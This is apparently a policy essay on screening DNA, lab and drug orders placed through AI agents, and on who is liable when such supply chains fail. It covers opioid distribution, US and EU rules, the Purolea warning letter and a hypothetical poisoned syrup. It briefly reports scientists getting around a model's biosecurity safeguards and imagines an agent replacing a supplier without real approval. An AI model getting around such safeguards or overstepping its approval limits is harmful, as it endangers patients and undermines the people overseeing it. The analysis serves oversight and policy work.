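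Distributors' ignorance of their competitors' sales was only part of the problem. The House Energy and Commerce Committee reported that distributors had sent 20.8 million opioid pills over about a decade to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, a town of some 3,000 people. Individual distributors hardly needed a national database to notice that their own shipments there were odd. In Colorado, the distributor McKesson processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious, according to the Justice Department. McKesson agreed in 2017 to pay $150 million to settle the government's claims about its reporting in several states. The DEA had the totals all along and did not stop the excessive shipments either.

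Every pharmacy that orders opioids has a DEA registration number, so its orders can be matched across the five distributors' records. Buyers of DNA and laboratory services have no such number to link their orders.

### Drugs that go missing at the plant

Diversion, the movement of legal drugs into illegal use, can also begin where the drugs are made. A contract manufacturer of opioid tablets needs its own DEA registration, and the agency limits how much active ingredient it may obtain each year. But the manufacturer still handles large quantities for sponsors located elsewhere.

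The main defence is to compare the materials that went in with the products that came out. In 2017 the manufacturer Mallinckrodt agreed to pay $35 million to settle claims that included poor record-keeping at its plant in Hobart, New York. The government alleged that the number of tablets in a batch sometimes differed from the number in the company's records. Missing tablets might have been scrapped or miscounted, but without accurate records nobody can rule out theft.

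Small thefts are hard to distinguish from normal waste in a single batch but easier to detect across many. Suppose a plant makes batches of a million tablets and loses 2 percent of each on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If somebody steals 2,000 tablets from a batch, the loss rises by 0.2 points, which is less than half a standard deviation. Over 50 batches, the thief takes 100,000 tablets. The average loss over those batches has a standard error of only 0.5 ÷ √50, or about 0.07 points, so the same 0.2-point increase is almost three standard errors.

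An agent that read every batch record could do this calculation each week. It would need a baseline from a period without theft, because if the thief had been stealing from the start, the "normal" 2 percent would already include the theft. Each sponsor also sees only its own batches, while the thief can take from every sponsor's, so the plant or the DEA is better placed to look for theft across sponsors.

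The Mallinckrodt case suggests that giving a company data from several distributors is not enough to ensure that it looks for suspicious sales. Mallinckrodt paid distributors rebates on certain sales and so received data on which pharmacies had bought its pills. This gave it a partial view across distributors years before Congress gave one to everybody. As part of the settlement, it agreed to use the data to look for suspicious sales.

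### Cloud laboratories and CROs

A cloud laboratory is a highly automated laboratory that customers operate remotely through software. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) noted that scientists have to tell a contract research organization (CRO) what experiment they want, but a cloud laboratory's operator may not know what its customers are running. It also put cloud laboratories' prices at about half those of a conventional CRO.

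*No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay published the month Ginkgo opened its service, gives a less alarming picture. It cites a RAND study that identified 15 cloud-laboratory organizations worldwide. Most appear to be private companies' internal platforms, and only a handful accept outside customers. Contracts at one of them, Emerald Cloud Lab, reportedly start above $250,000 a year, and running an experiment takes long discussions with staff, who ask what it is for, so a customer with a harmful purpose would face difficult questions.

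These accounts are seven years apart and disagree about how much the operator knows. The later one is more convincing about the present because it describes what a new customer has to go through. But the conversations that provide protection in that account are largely a by-product of clumsy software, and companies that sell laboratory automation are working hard to eliminate them. Ginkgo already advertises runs at $39 each, which is closer to the service described in 2019 than to a $250,000 contract.

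*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) treats cloud laboratories as possible targets of illicit procurement and finds that their awareness of the risk varies. It recommends that they screen the DNA customers send, screen experimental protocols, and verify customers' identities. Operators have a selfish reason to screen DNA and protocols, since their own engineers work next to the machines.

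According to the essay, conventional CROs are a greater concern because people there work by hand and can take on unusual, small-scale jobs that don't suit robots. Those people can refuse, and they know more about the experiment than a machine does. But CROs also make it harder for other suppliers to see who the client is. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that CROs and contract manufacturers are among the main buyers of synthetic DNA. When a CRO orders DNA for a client, the DNA company sees a respectable CRO as its customer, so nobody has checked the client unless the CRO has.

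### The rules in December 2026

Most of the new rules concern DNA, and they differ mainly in whom they bind.

| Measure | Status | Who must comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening | Issued November 5, 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must buy from approved suppliers | Loss of funding, and up to five years without eligibility for more |
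| California AB 1864 | Signed September 30, 2026 | Companies that make DNA or DNA-making machines in California or sell them there | Up to $5,000 a day |
| US Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | Introduced January 2026, not passed | DNA suppliers generally | Up to $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for an organization |
| UK screening guidance | In use since October 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | None |
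| EU Biotech Act | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | Businesses that make or sell DNA in the EU | Up to 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue |

The November policy is the most detailed. Approved suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. NIST will also run trial attacks on the software and the suppliers. Until now the government has relied mostly on suppliers' own attestations, which have the same weakness as an untested certificate of analysis. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) adds that suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep screening records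 for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. They must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized, except for limited offline use on terms that NIST has checked. Without this rule, a laboratory that owned a machine could avoid suppliers' checks.

The large gap is in privately funded work. If investors paid for the migraine tablet, neither the sponsor nor its agent would have to use an approved supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Many suppliers will probably screen every customer because running two systems is inconvenient, but NTI notes that nothing requires them to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

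California's law covers private buyers. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), makes the federal screening framework of September 2024 binding in the state, turns each "should" into a requirement, and excludes any later version unless the legislature votes to adopt it. Five weeks after the governor signed the law, the White House replaced that framework, so suppliers in California may have to satisfy both the abandoned federal standard and its successor. The 2024 framework includes a duty to look for orders that are harmless separately but dangerous together, and that duty takes effect in California in October 2027.

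The Senate bill would apply nationally and, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would require suppliers to screen orders, verify customers' identities, undergo audits and support a privacy-protecting way to detect split orders. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* calls such screening a "stopgap" while the government works out broader biosecurity rules. NTI wants Congress to merge the bill with a similar House bill early in the session that begins in January 2027. The industry is unusually keen on such rules. Gammack complains that careful companies pay for screening, delay some orders and turn away revenue, while a competitor that skips screening may win the sale. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), scientists, technologists and former White House officials call for mandatory screening and recordkeeping.

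The White House policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for the riskiest biological research and requires each organization involved to attest that its work is not of that kind, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The government's summary of the policy does not mention checks on orders.

Outside these places, screening is inconsistent. Zakaria and colleagues report public evidence of screening at only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers, though others may screen without advertising it. US rules could still affect many foreign suppliers, because American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins expect companies abroad to adopt screening to keep those customers.

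Little of this is about AI agents. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the November policy puts duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on AI model developers.

### One real order in a thousand flags

Even a very good check produces mostly false alarms if illicit orders are rare. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, of which 10 are illicit. The check flags 95 percent of illicit orders and wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate ones. Each year it will flag 9.5 illicit orders on average and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so roughly one flag in a thousand will be correct.

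The figure of 10 illicit orders is invented, and nobody knows the true number. If there were only one, about one flag in 10,000 would identify an illicit order.

At half an hour each, 10,000 flags would take 5,000 hours to review, so about three full-time reviewers could cover the whole industry. Keeping them alert would be harder, because each would clear thousands of innocent customers a year and meet perhaps three illicit ones. Clearing the next customer would almost always be right. Planted errors could test whether the reviewers were still paying attention, as with people who review an agent's work.

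Verified identity and purpose help because they supply different evidence. Suppose a second check of the customers behind the flagged orders detects 90 percent of the illicit customers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the legitimate ones.

| | Illicit orders | Legitimate orders |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged because of what the customer wants | 9.5 | About 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the customer check | 8.55 | About 100 |

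With both checks, about one flag in 13 is real, which is enough to hold a reviewer's attention. The same result follows from the odds that an order is illicit, which start at about 1 to 100,000. The order check is 95 times as likely to flag an illicit order as a legitimate one (0.95 ÷ 0.01), so its flag raises the odds to about 1 to 1,050. The customer check multiplies them by another 90, to about 1 to 12.

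The multiplication is valid only if the checks fail independently, and they may not, because a determined criminal will try to look respectable. If the customer check caught only half of the illicit customers, 4.75 real cases would remain among about 105 flags. Reviewers could still manage that list, but more than half of the illicit orders would go through. Purpose therefore matters as well as identity, since an employee of a real institute would pass an identity check but might not be able to name an approved project that needs the material. Esvelt would ship hazardous sequences only to legitimate researchers whose work a biosafety authority has approved.

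*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes three tiers of customer verification for biological AI tools, modelled on the rules against money laundering. It argues that checking users is more dependable than checking content because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. The banking model is reasonable to borrow, provided the strictest tier applies to few people. If every student who ordered a routine gene had to produce a letter from a biosafety officer, laboratories would look for suppliers that didn't require one.

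### An agent that knows the plan

A coordinating agent may have access to the whole plan, so it could detect a dangerous combination of orders that no contractor can see, and refuse to place them. It could also alert someone, most naturally the sponsor. If the sponsor is the suspected wrongdoer, it is unclear whether the agent should alert the firm that sells it or a public authority, and both would soon face large numbers of false alarms, as the DNA suppliers do.

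The agent could also attach the sponsor's verified name, the approved purpose and a project number to each order, using the signed permissions that Tomašev and colleagues proposed for tracing work. A supplier could then check the customer in seconds instead of through a chain of emails, and a CRO could no longer place orders for an unnamed client. The project number would reveal very little by itself, but suppliers could use it to discover that their orders were part of the same project.

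All this assumes that the agent has been honest and that its user has been honest with it, since an agent knows the whole plan only if somebody has told it. Models also differ greatly in their willingness to carry out improper instructions, and their safeguards can fail. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around its models' biosecurity safeguards. The company did not assert that the scientists meant any harm, but a safeguard that a well-meaning scientist can get around will not reliably stop anyone else.

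An agent can make detection harder without anyone intending it. If it orders through the account of the firm that operates it, the supplier may see only that firm, much as buyers in Panama saw only a Spanish trader. If the firm has thousands of users, checking the account holder's identity would not show which of them wanted the goods.

Seeking multiple quotes also increases the screening workload. If an agent asks 10 suppliers for a quote on every order, and each supplier screens requests before quoting, a million orders become 10 million requests to screen. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, false alarms rise from 10,000 to 100,000, even though the number of criminals stays the same.

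AI agents make split orders less useful as a clue to illicit customers. Suppose that before agents, 1 percent of legitimate customers split their purchases among suppliers, while every illicit customer did. An illicit customer was then 100 times as likely to split an order as a legitimate one. If agents looking for low prices lead half of the legitimate customers to split theirs, the ratio falls to two, and a split order is almost useless to an investigator as evidence. Honest agents would have to label their split orders as parts of one project to restore the clue.

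At a cloud laboratory today, the engineer who helps set up an experiment has to understand it, and can question the customer about it. Connecting a customer's agent directly to a robot removes that conversation, which is the hardest loss to measure. The supplier could have its own agent ask about the purpose of every order, even when an engineer might forget to. But that agent would have only the other agent's answers to go on, whereas an engineer might remember that the same customer had previously given a different reason.

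An agent that passes on who the sponsor is and what the order is for would probably improve screening of orders from established sponsors, since much current screening relies on what customers write on a form. It could easily make screening worse for orders from unknown customers. The supplier can influence the outcome by refusing orders from agents that do not name the person or company they act for.

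### Comparing orders across suppliers

An agent will not see what other agents buy, so suppliers would still need a way to compare orders.

| Arrangement | What suppliers share | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate screening | Nothing | Nobody sees a dangerous combination |
| Pooled totals, as in ARCOS | The quantity each customer bought | A total is useful only if the danger lies in the quantity |
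| Central screening | Complete orders | One organization learns every customer's plans |
| Privacy-preserving screening | Coded orders that nobody can read directly | More computing, and matches that are hard to explain |

The opioid system can use totals because 100,000 pills are suspicious whoever supplied them. With DNA or laboratory work, the danger usually depends on what the pieces are, so counting parcels would not reveal it and somebody has to compare their contents.

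A central service that read every order would be the simplest solution, but also the hardest to get companies to accept. A drug company's DNA orders can reveal which disease it is working on well before it publishes anything. Competitors would dislike depending on one database, and anyone who broke into it would get the whole industry's research plans and a ready-made list of hazardous orders.

Privacy-preserving screening tries to compare orders without exposing them. In one version, each supplier turns the details of an order into codes, using a secret key split among several organizations so that none of them can decode anything alone. Identical details produce identical codes, so a computer can search the codes for worrying combinations. It alerts people only when it finds one, and they then open only the orders involved. The other orders stay private unless the organizations holding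 the key collude.

The coding does not reduce false alarms, and comparing orders with one another can produce many of them. A million orders a year form about 500 billion possible pairs. If the software wrongly matched one pair in a billion, it would report about 500 false matches a year, and combinations of three or more orders would add to these.

Verified identity helps here as well. Suppose 100,000 customers place 10 orders each and the service compares only orders from the same customer. Each customer's orders form 45 pairs, so the service compares 4.5 million pairs in total. At the same error rate, a false match would occur about once in two centuries. But the service would miss any customer who appeared under more than one name. Pharmacies' DEA registrations solve that problem for opioids. Somebody would have to create an equivalent for laboratory customers, and an agent acting for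 a sponsor would have to use it.

Cost is a fair objection to screening, particularly from small suppliers. Zakaria and colleagues point out that companies that screen bear the cost while everyone benefits, so companies that do not screen can undercut them. They also cite analyses for the UK and the EU in which the likely cost of doing nothing was substantially greater than the cost of screening. Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed likelihood of a disaster. A shared service would cost each company less than building its own, but each would still need staff to handle matches.

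Methods that analyze orders together are also still "nascent", according to Zakaria and colleagues, and the MIT result suggests that many suppliers could improve their ordinary customer checks first. Cooperation between countries may develop even more slowly. Mehta and Hopkins note that distrust between the United States and China can keep suppliers from sharing information about suspicious customers, although the largest Chinese suppliers have joined the industry consortium.

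Suppliers must also decide how much to publish about their checks. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) set goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post from the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90 percent to identify hazardous sequences in realistic tests, without making DNA expensive or slow to buy. They also want enough uncertainty that a criminal can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. This uncertainty is sensible, but it conflicts with an honest sponsor's need to know whether its suppliers screen properly. California requires suppliers to post their attestations on a public website, and the federal government will publish a list of approved suppliers. A reasonable compromise would be to publish which suppliers have passed an independent test, but keep the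 details of the test and any failures between the supplier and the tester.

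## Who answers in law when the chain fails

Screening and audits miss some dangerous work, and the law must then determine who is responsible for it. Drug regulators settled much of that question long before AI agents existed. A drug's sponsor may pay other firms to do nearly everything, but it must still ensure that the drug is sound. It is less certain who compensates injured patients, especially when software made one of the decisions.

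### The sponsor keeps the duty

Since 1975, FDA has regarded outside laboratories and packers as an extension of the manufacturer's own plant, under eCFR's *Contract facilities (including consulting laboratories) utilized as extramural facilities by pharmaceutical manufacturers* (21 CFR 200.10). The manufacturer is therefore also responsible for a contractor's dirty equipment. FDA may tell the manufacturer what inspectors found at a contractor, and it treats a contractor that accepts the work as having agreed to this. But the agency only "reserves the right" to share its findings, so a manufacturer that relies on FDA for warnings may never receive one.

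Under 21 CFR 211.22, a manufacturer's quality unit has authority over specifications, and many orders from AI agents contain specifications. An agent that tells a manufacturer to accept a slightly lower grade of glycerin, for example, has written a specification that needs the quality unit's approval.

Quality agreements can divide the tasks but not these duties, as two more of FDA's hypothetical cases from 2016 illustrate. In one, a manufacturer makes an injectable drug using broken equipment with leaking seals. The agreement makes the sponsor responsible for maintenance, but FDA would still find the manufacturer in violation for continuing to make the drug. In the other, a laboratory keeps getting failing results with a method from the sponsor's approved application, and argues that fixing the method is not its job. FDA might still cite the laboratory, and might also cite the sponsor for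 not monitoring it.

The guidance also recommends that the agreement specify who reports and approves changes, including a change of ingredient supplier. A contract manufacturer that hires a subcontractor can itself count as an owner, in which case it takes on an owner's duties in addition to its existing ones, and the original owner keeps its own.

European rules have much the same effect. Under Chapter 7 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the company that contracts out work is ultimately responsible for controlling it. The company must first check that the contractor is competent and may legally do the job. The contractor may not pass the work to a third party until the company has evaluated and approved the arrangement. A contract manufacturer whose agent sent samples to a cheaper laboratory without that approval would break the rule even if the results were correct.

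### Trial duties can move, but only in writing

In clinical trials, by contrast, 21 CFR 312.52 lets a sponsor transfer any or all of its trial obligations to a contract research organization (CRO). The transfer must be in writing, and the sponsor keeps any obligation the document does not cover, according to LegalFix's *Transfer of obligations to a contract research organization*. FDA can then act against the CRO for breaking those obligations as it would against a sponsor. The sponsor must give FDA either a list of the obligations it has transferred or a statement that it has transferred all of them, according to FDA's *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations*.

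This default bears on the Ketek study, in which no witness could say who had chosen the doctor who committed fraud. The version of the rules on CustomsMobile lists selecting qualified investigators among a sponsor's general responsibilities. Unless Aventis had given that job to PPD in writing, Aventis remained responsible for it, no matter whose list the doctor's name came from.

A clinical trial sponsor's written transfer of duties to a contractor affects whom the FDA can pursue, but it does not stop patients from suing the sponsor. Elaine Tseng, a partner at the law firm King & Spalding, told a conference that sponsors cannot shift potential liability by delegating, according to FDAnews' *Sponsors' Delegation Won't Transfer Liability to CROs*.

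ICH E6(R3), the international standard for clinical trials finalized in January 2025, brings the rules for trials closer to those for manufacturing. A sponsor may transfer activities to service providers but keeps ultimate responsibility for participants' safety and the reliability of the data. The sponsor should assess each provider before choosing it, have access to the information needed to oversee it, and oversee important work that the provider subcontracts. FDA has adopted the standard as guidance, which does not override the regulation on written transfers.

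An AI agent cannot take over a sponsor's obligations as a contract research organization (CRO) can. eCFR's *Definitions and interpretations* defines a CRO as a "person" that assumes them as an independent contractor, and an agent has no legal personality. The firm that sells the agent could sign a contract to assume them, but few software companies would want FDA to treat them as sponsors. Unless the firm signs, the sponsor remains responsible for everything the agent does in a trial.

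### Officers who did not know

US law can also punish the people who run a company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, when FDA found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and again in 1972. A jury convicted him, the judge fined him $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Park knew about the problem because FDA had written to him, and he had asked subordinates to deal with it. Under the Court's reasoning, the prosecution had to show that his position gave him the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. It did not have to prove that he knew about the problem.

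The same statute covers drugs. A first offence is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison. Prosecutors seldom use the doctrine, and courts seldom imprison anyone under it, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak. The government had accepted that neither man knew the eggs were contaminated.

An officer can escape conviction by showing that he or she was powerless to prevent the violation. An executive who let an agent change suppliers would have trouble with that defence, because the executive chose to give that permission and could have withdrawn it. The doctrine is harsher than Thompson's standard, which would first require deciding whether the executive's ignorance was negligent. The doctrine's advantage is that senior executives gain little by staying ignorant.

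### Purolea: an agent as regulatory adviser

In April 2026 FDA applied these old rules to AI agents in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter to a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. Inspectors had visited the firm the previous October, and the owner told them that she used AI agents to help it comply with FDA's regulations. The agents had written drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the templates for each batch record.

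The inspectors found that the firm had sold its products without process validation, which means collecting evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes the intended drug. The owner replied that she had not known the law required it, because the agent had never told her.

FDA did not accept this. It cited 211.22(c), the clause on approving procedures and specifications, because nobody had properly reviewed what the agents wrote. If the firm resumed production and used AI for such work, an authorized human in its quality unit would have to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The firm had already stopped making drugs, though some of its products were still on the market.

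The firm's use of AI was only one of its problems, and better AI-written documents would not have made its products safe. Inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in the plant, and a loading door that opened the production area to the outdoors. The firm released products without testing them for microbes and accepted suppliers' certificates without checking that they were reliable. It also sold unapproved remedies for shingles and genital herpes.

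The letter concerns document drafting at one firm, Purolea, which had no agent choosing or coordinating contractors. A warning letter is also not a court ruling. But it does show that FDA thinks its existing rules cover agents. Read literally, the letter's demand for human clearance could also cover every specification that a coordinating agent sends to a laboratory, which might be hundreds a week.

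Human clearance would not necessarily have helped Purolea either. The agent left out process validation, and a reviewer would have had to know it was missing, which the owner didn't. A firm that hires an agent because it lacks regulatory expertise probably also lacks anyone who can check the agent's advice, so FDA sensibly advised the firm to bring in a qualified consultant as well.

### Europe's draft rules on AI in manufacturing

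The EU has proposed a stricter approach. It worked with PIC/S, an international association of drug inspectorates, to draft *Annex 22*, an addition to its guide to good manufacturing practice. The draft covers AI in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would allow only models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI, including large language models, "should not be used" in these applications. Companies could use it for other work, provided qualified people made sure its output was suitable.

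Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the word "agent" does not appear in the draft. But the ban would cover most AI agents, because they run on large language models. Choosing an ingredient supplier would presumably count as critical. It is less clear whether an agent could recommend one for a person to approve.

The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* invited comments on draft Annex 22, which had received about 1,300 by October 2025. At a February 2026 meeting, industry associations asked for permission to use generative AI in critical work under a risk-based framework, and EMA expected to finish the annex by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). By June, the expected publication date was early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026). The annex was still a draft on November 4, 2026, according to Pharmaceutical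 Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

EMA is reconsidering the ban. On June 30 and July 1, 2026, it held a workshop on whether guardrails could make generative AI safe enough (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice*). One question was whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. EMA's Brendan Cuddy told Cell & Gene (2026) that the comments favoured judging each use by its risk rather than by its technology.

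Supporters of the ban can argue that these models are hard to test. Drapeau notes that a drug company cannot prove that its test cases were absent from a language model's training data. The vendor may also change the model without the company noticing, so last month's test results may be from a different system. He still thinks the argument over the ban matters less than it seems. People are inconsistent too, and the industry handles this by qualifying them for particular jobs and making a named person answer for each decision. He would qualify a specific reviewer to use a specific version of a system for one task, and reassess if the reviewer, version or task changed.

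The draft already contains a version of this idea. If a company tests a model less because a person makes the final decision, it has to monitor that person's performance as it would any other manual process. The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes in Pharmaceutical Online how such a person can fail. A client's AI tool classified manufacturing problems by risk, and quality staff approved each classification. The tool rated every problem at one packaging site as medium or low, because it had learned from a site that made sterile products and looked for words such as "sterile". Each rating looked plausible, and nobody noticed the mistake until somebody compared several months of ratings.

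### Compensation when software is involved

Drug regulators can close a plant or block a product, but injured patients usually have to claim compensation under ordinary liability law. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive will change that law for products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A 1985 directive continues to cover older products. Under both, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anybody was careless.

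The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A software company can be liable for defects that its later updates introduce, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale.

Claimants will also find it easier to prove their case. If a company fails to disclose evidence when ordered to by a court, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A vendor that kept no record of its agent's decisions could therefore be worse off than one with unfavourable records. Only individuals can claim, so a sponsor that lost a batch because of its agent would have to rely on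 its contract.

A companion law, the AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022, would have covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume in some circumstances that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it did not expect agreement on the proposal, and withdrew it later that year. A patient who accuses a sponsor of supervising its agent carelessly still has to prove the claim under national rules, which differ between member states.

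Since January 1, 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to everyone from the model's developer to the sponsor. Defendants can still raise other defences, such as that they could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was more at fault.

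### A two-person company and a new supplier

Suppose a company with two employees, a chief executive and a head of quality, sells the migraine drug as a children's syrup, which a contract manufacturer makes. The company rents a coordinating agent from a start-up, which built it on a large developer's language model. The chief executive tells the agent to keep the syrup in stock and keep costs down.

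The usual glycerin supplier falls behind. The agent finds a cheaper broker and sends the manufacturer a revised specification naming the broker as the source. The change appears in a weekly list of 60 items, which the head of quality approves in four minutes. The manufacturer accepts the broker's certificate without testing the glycerin, which contains diethylene glycol. Thirty children suffer kidney damage, and the broker has disappeared. The losses are $2 million per child, or $60 million in total.

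| Party | Did it have a duty? | Could it have prevented the harm? | What can it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Yes, to approve the specification and the finished syrup | Yes, by evaluating the broker | $0.4 million in cash and $5 million of insurance |
| Its two officers | Yes, because they had authority over the work | Yes, by limiting the agent's permissions or rejecting the change | Their savings |
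| Contract manufacturer | Yes, to test ingredients and follow GMP | Yes, with one test | $40 million of insurance |
| Agent vendor | None under drug law, but possibly under its contract and liability law | Probably, by making the agent stop before changing a supplier | $2 million |
| Model developer | As for the vendor, but less directly | Perhaps, by training the model to question such changes | The full amount |

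The contract manufacturer is the easiest party to hold accountable. It skipped a required test for a well-known poison, and FDA would not accept the sponsor's approval of the broker as an excuse. FDA's guidance on changes gave the manufacturer another reason to stop and ask who had authorized the new source. This version of the case has no accountability gap, because the manufacturer could have prevented the harm and can be made to answer for it.

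The sponsor would also be liable, because FDA regards contractors as extensions of the sponsor. The owner's excuse at Purolea would fail here too. Both officers could also face prosecution under the *Park* doctrine. The chief executive had the authority to limit what the agent could change, and the head of quality had the authority to reject the change. In a company of two, neither could claim that someone else was in charge of suppliers.

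It is less clear whether the vendor is liable. It could argue that its agent did what the chief executive asked, within the permissions the company had set. The families would answer that an agent sold to drug companies should not be able to replace an ingredient supplier without a separate approval. They could claim under the new European directive that the agent was a defective product, but they would have to show that the defect led to the injury even though a careless manufacturer and a criminal broker also played a part. The vendor's contract probably caps what the sponsor can recover at a year's fees, but the cap would not bind the children, who did not sign the contract.

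The model developer has the most money and the weakest connection to the harm. Under the directive, its model could count as a component of the agent, and the developer would then be liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. But a general-purpose model that follows a reasonable instruction to cut costs is not obviously defective. Making the developer pay would help these families, but it would also give developers a reason to keep their models out of medicine, including the uses that would catch bad certificates.

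Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that this kind of split undermines the usual way of assigning responsibility. A developer knows how its model tends to fail but not how customers will use it, while customers know the use but often not the failures. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated company primarily responsible while recognizing that developers and vendors also shape the risk. Their argument is fair for faults hidden in the model, but the split matters less in the syrup case, because the chief executive did not need to understand language models to require approval for new suppliers.

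Either of two changes to the facts would make the outcome much worse. If the manufacturer were insolvent and a court cleared the model developer, the remaining companies could pay $7.4 million, or about 12 percent of the losses. If the glycerin had contained a contaminant that the required tests could not detect, as in the heparin case, the manufacturer would have had no reasonable way to prevent the harm. A court might still make it compensate the families, even though it had done what the rules required, because product liability does not depend on fault.

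### Compulsory insurance

Requiring sponsors to carry insurance would deal with the shortage of money, which also threatened the volunteers after TeGenero went bankrupt. Decades ago, after the thalidomide disaster, Germany made drug companies liable without fault for certain injuries from their medicines and required them to hold insurance or a bank guarantee to cover that liability. The limit is currently €120 million for any one medicine. EU rules also require arrangements to compensate people injured in clinical trials. US federal rules only require researchers to tell participants in riskier trials whether any compensation is available.

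The insurance premium might be tolerable. If the syrup company had a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of causing a $60 million disaster, the expected loss would be $30,000 a year, and an insurer would charge somewhat more. If an unsupervised agent raised the chance to 1 in 200, the expected loss would rise to $300,000 a year. A company that couldn't afford the premium would have to supervise its agent or stop selling the syrup. Either outcome seems better than leaving the children's families to bear the risk.

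Insurers would need to know which of those figures was closer to the truth, and they have few past cases to estimate it from. Some may exclude the risk instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A law that made insurance compulsory would have to forbid such exclusions, or a sponsor could hold a valid policy that did not cover its agent's decisions. Insurance also does little to prevent harm unless the insurer checks how the company works and charges careless companies more.

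### Liability firebreaks

Instructions can go wrong gradually as they pass down a chain. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organizations for the range of instructions a subordinate follows without thinking. A language model usually complies unless a request is clearly forbidden. In the syrup case, an instruction to save money became a search for suppliers and then a new specification, and no single step looked forbidden.

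One proposed remedy is the liability firebreak, a point in the chain where an agent can pass a task along only if its operator accepts liability for everything downstream. Otherwise, the agent must stop and ask a human for fresh authority. The proposal includes stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo. Ordering a sample of glycerin would not need one, but putting the glycerin into a medicine would.

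Suppose the vendor earns $2 for each order its agent places, and a change of supplier has a one in a million chance of causing $60 million in harm. Accepting liability would cost the vendor $60 on average, so it would have the agent stop and ask a person. For a humidity test, the expected harm might be less than a cent, so the vendor would accept liability and let the agent proceed without asking. The firebreak would thus require people's attention only for the risky orders.

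This works only if the vendor can pay. A vendor with $1 million cannot lose more than that, so accepting liability for the supplier change would cost it only about $1 on average. Since it would earn $2, it would let the order through. The companies least able to pay would therefore accept the most risk, unless the law or the sponsor also required them to hold enough insurance. A sponsor could require this in its contract with the vendor, but many two-person companies lack the bargaining power to refuse the vendor's standard terms.

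A vendor's acceptance would also be a kind of attestation. Because the vendor would have money at stake, it would be worth more than the signed summaries described earlier, provided the vendor could pay.

### The approver as a crumple zone

When the agent does stop to ask for approval, a person has to answer. European drug law already has a strong version of the named human approver. Before a manufacturer releases a batch, a Qualified Person with specified training and experience must certify that it meets the requirements. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects this duty. An approver who could lose their professional standing has a reason to refuse a bad batch, and can cite the law if the chief executive objects.

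The head of quality in the syrup case had little more than a title, and went through 60 items in four minutes, or four seconds each. The company could truthfully tell investigators that a named human had approved the broker, but it would be misleading to suggest that anybody had considered the decision.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for it, which protects the system and the company behind it.

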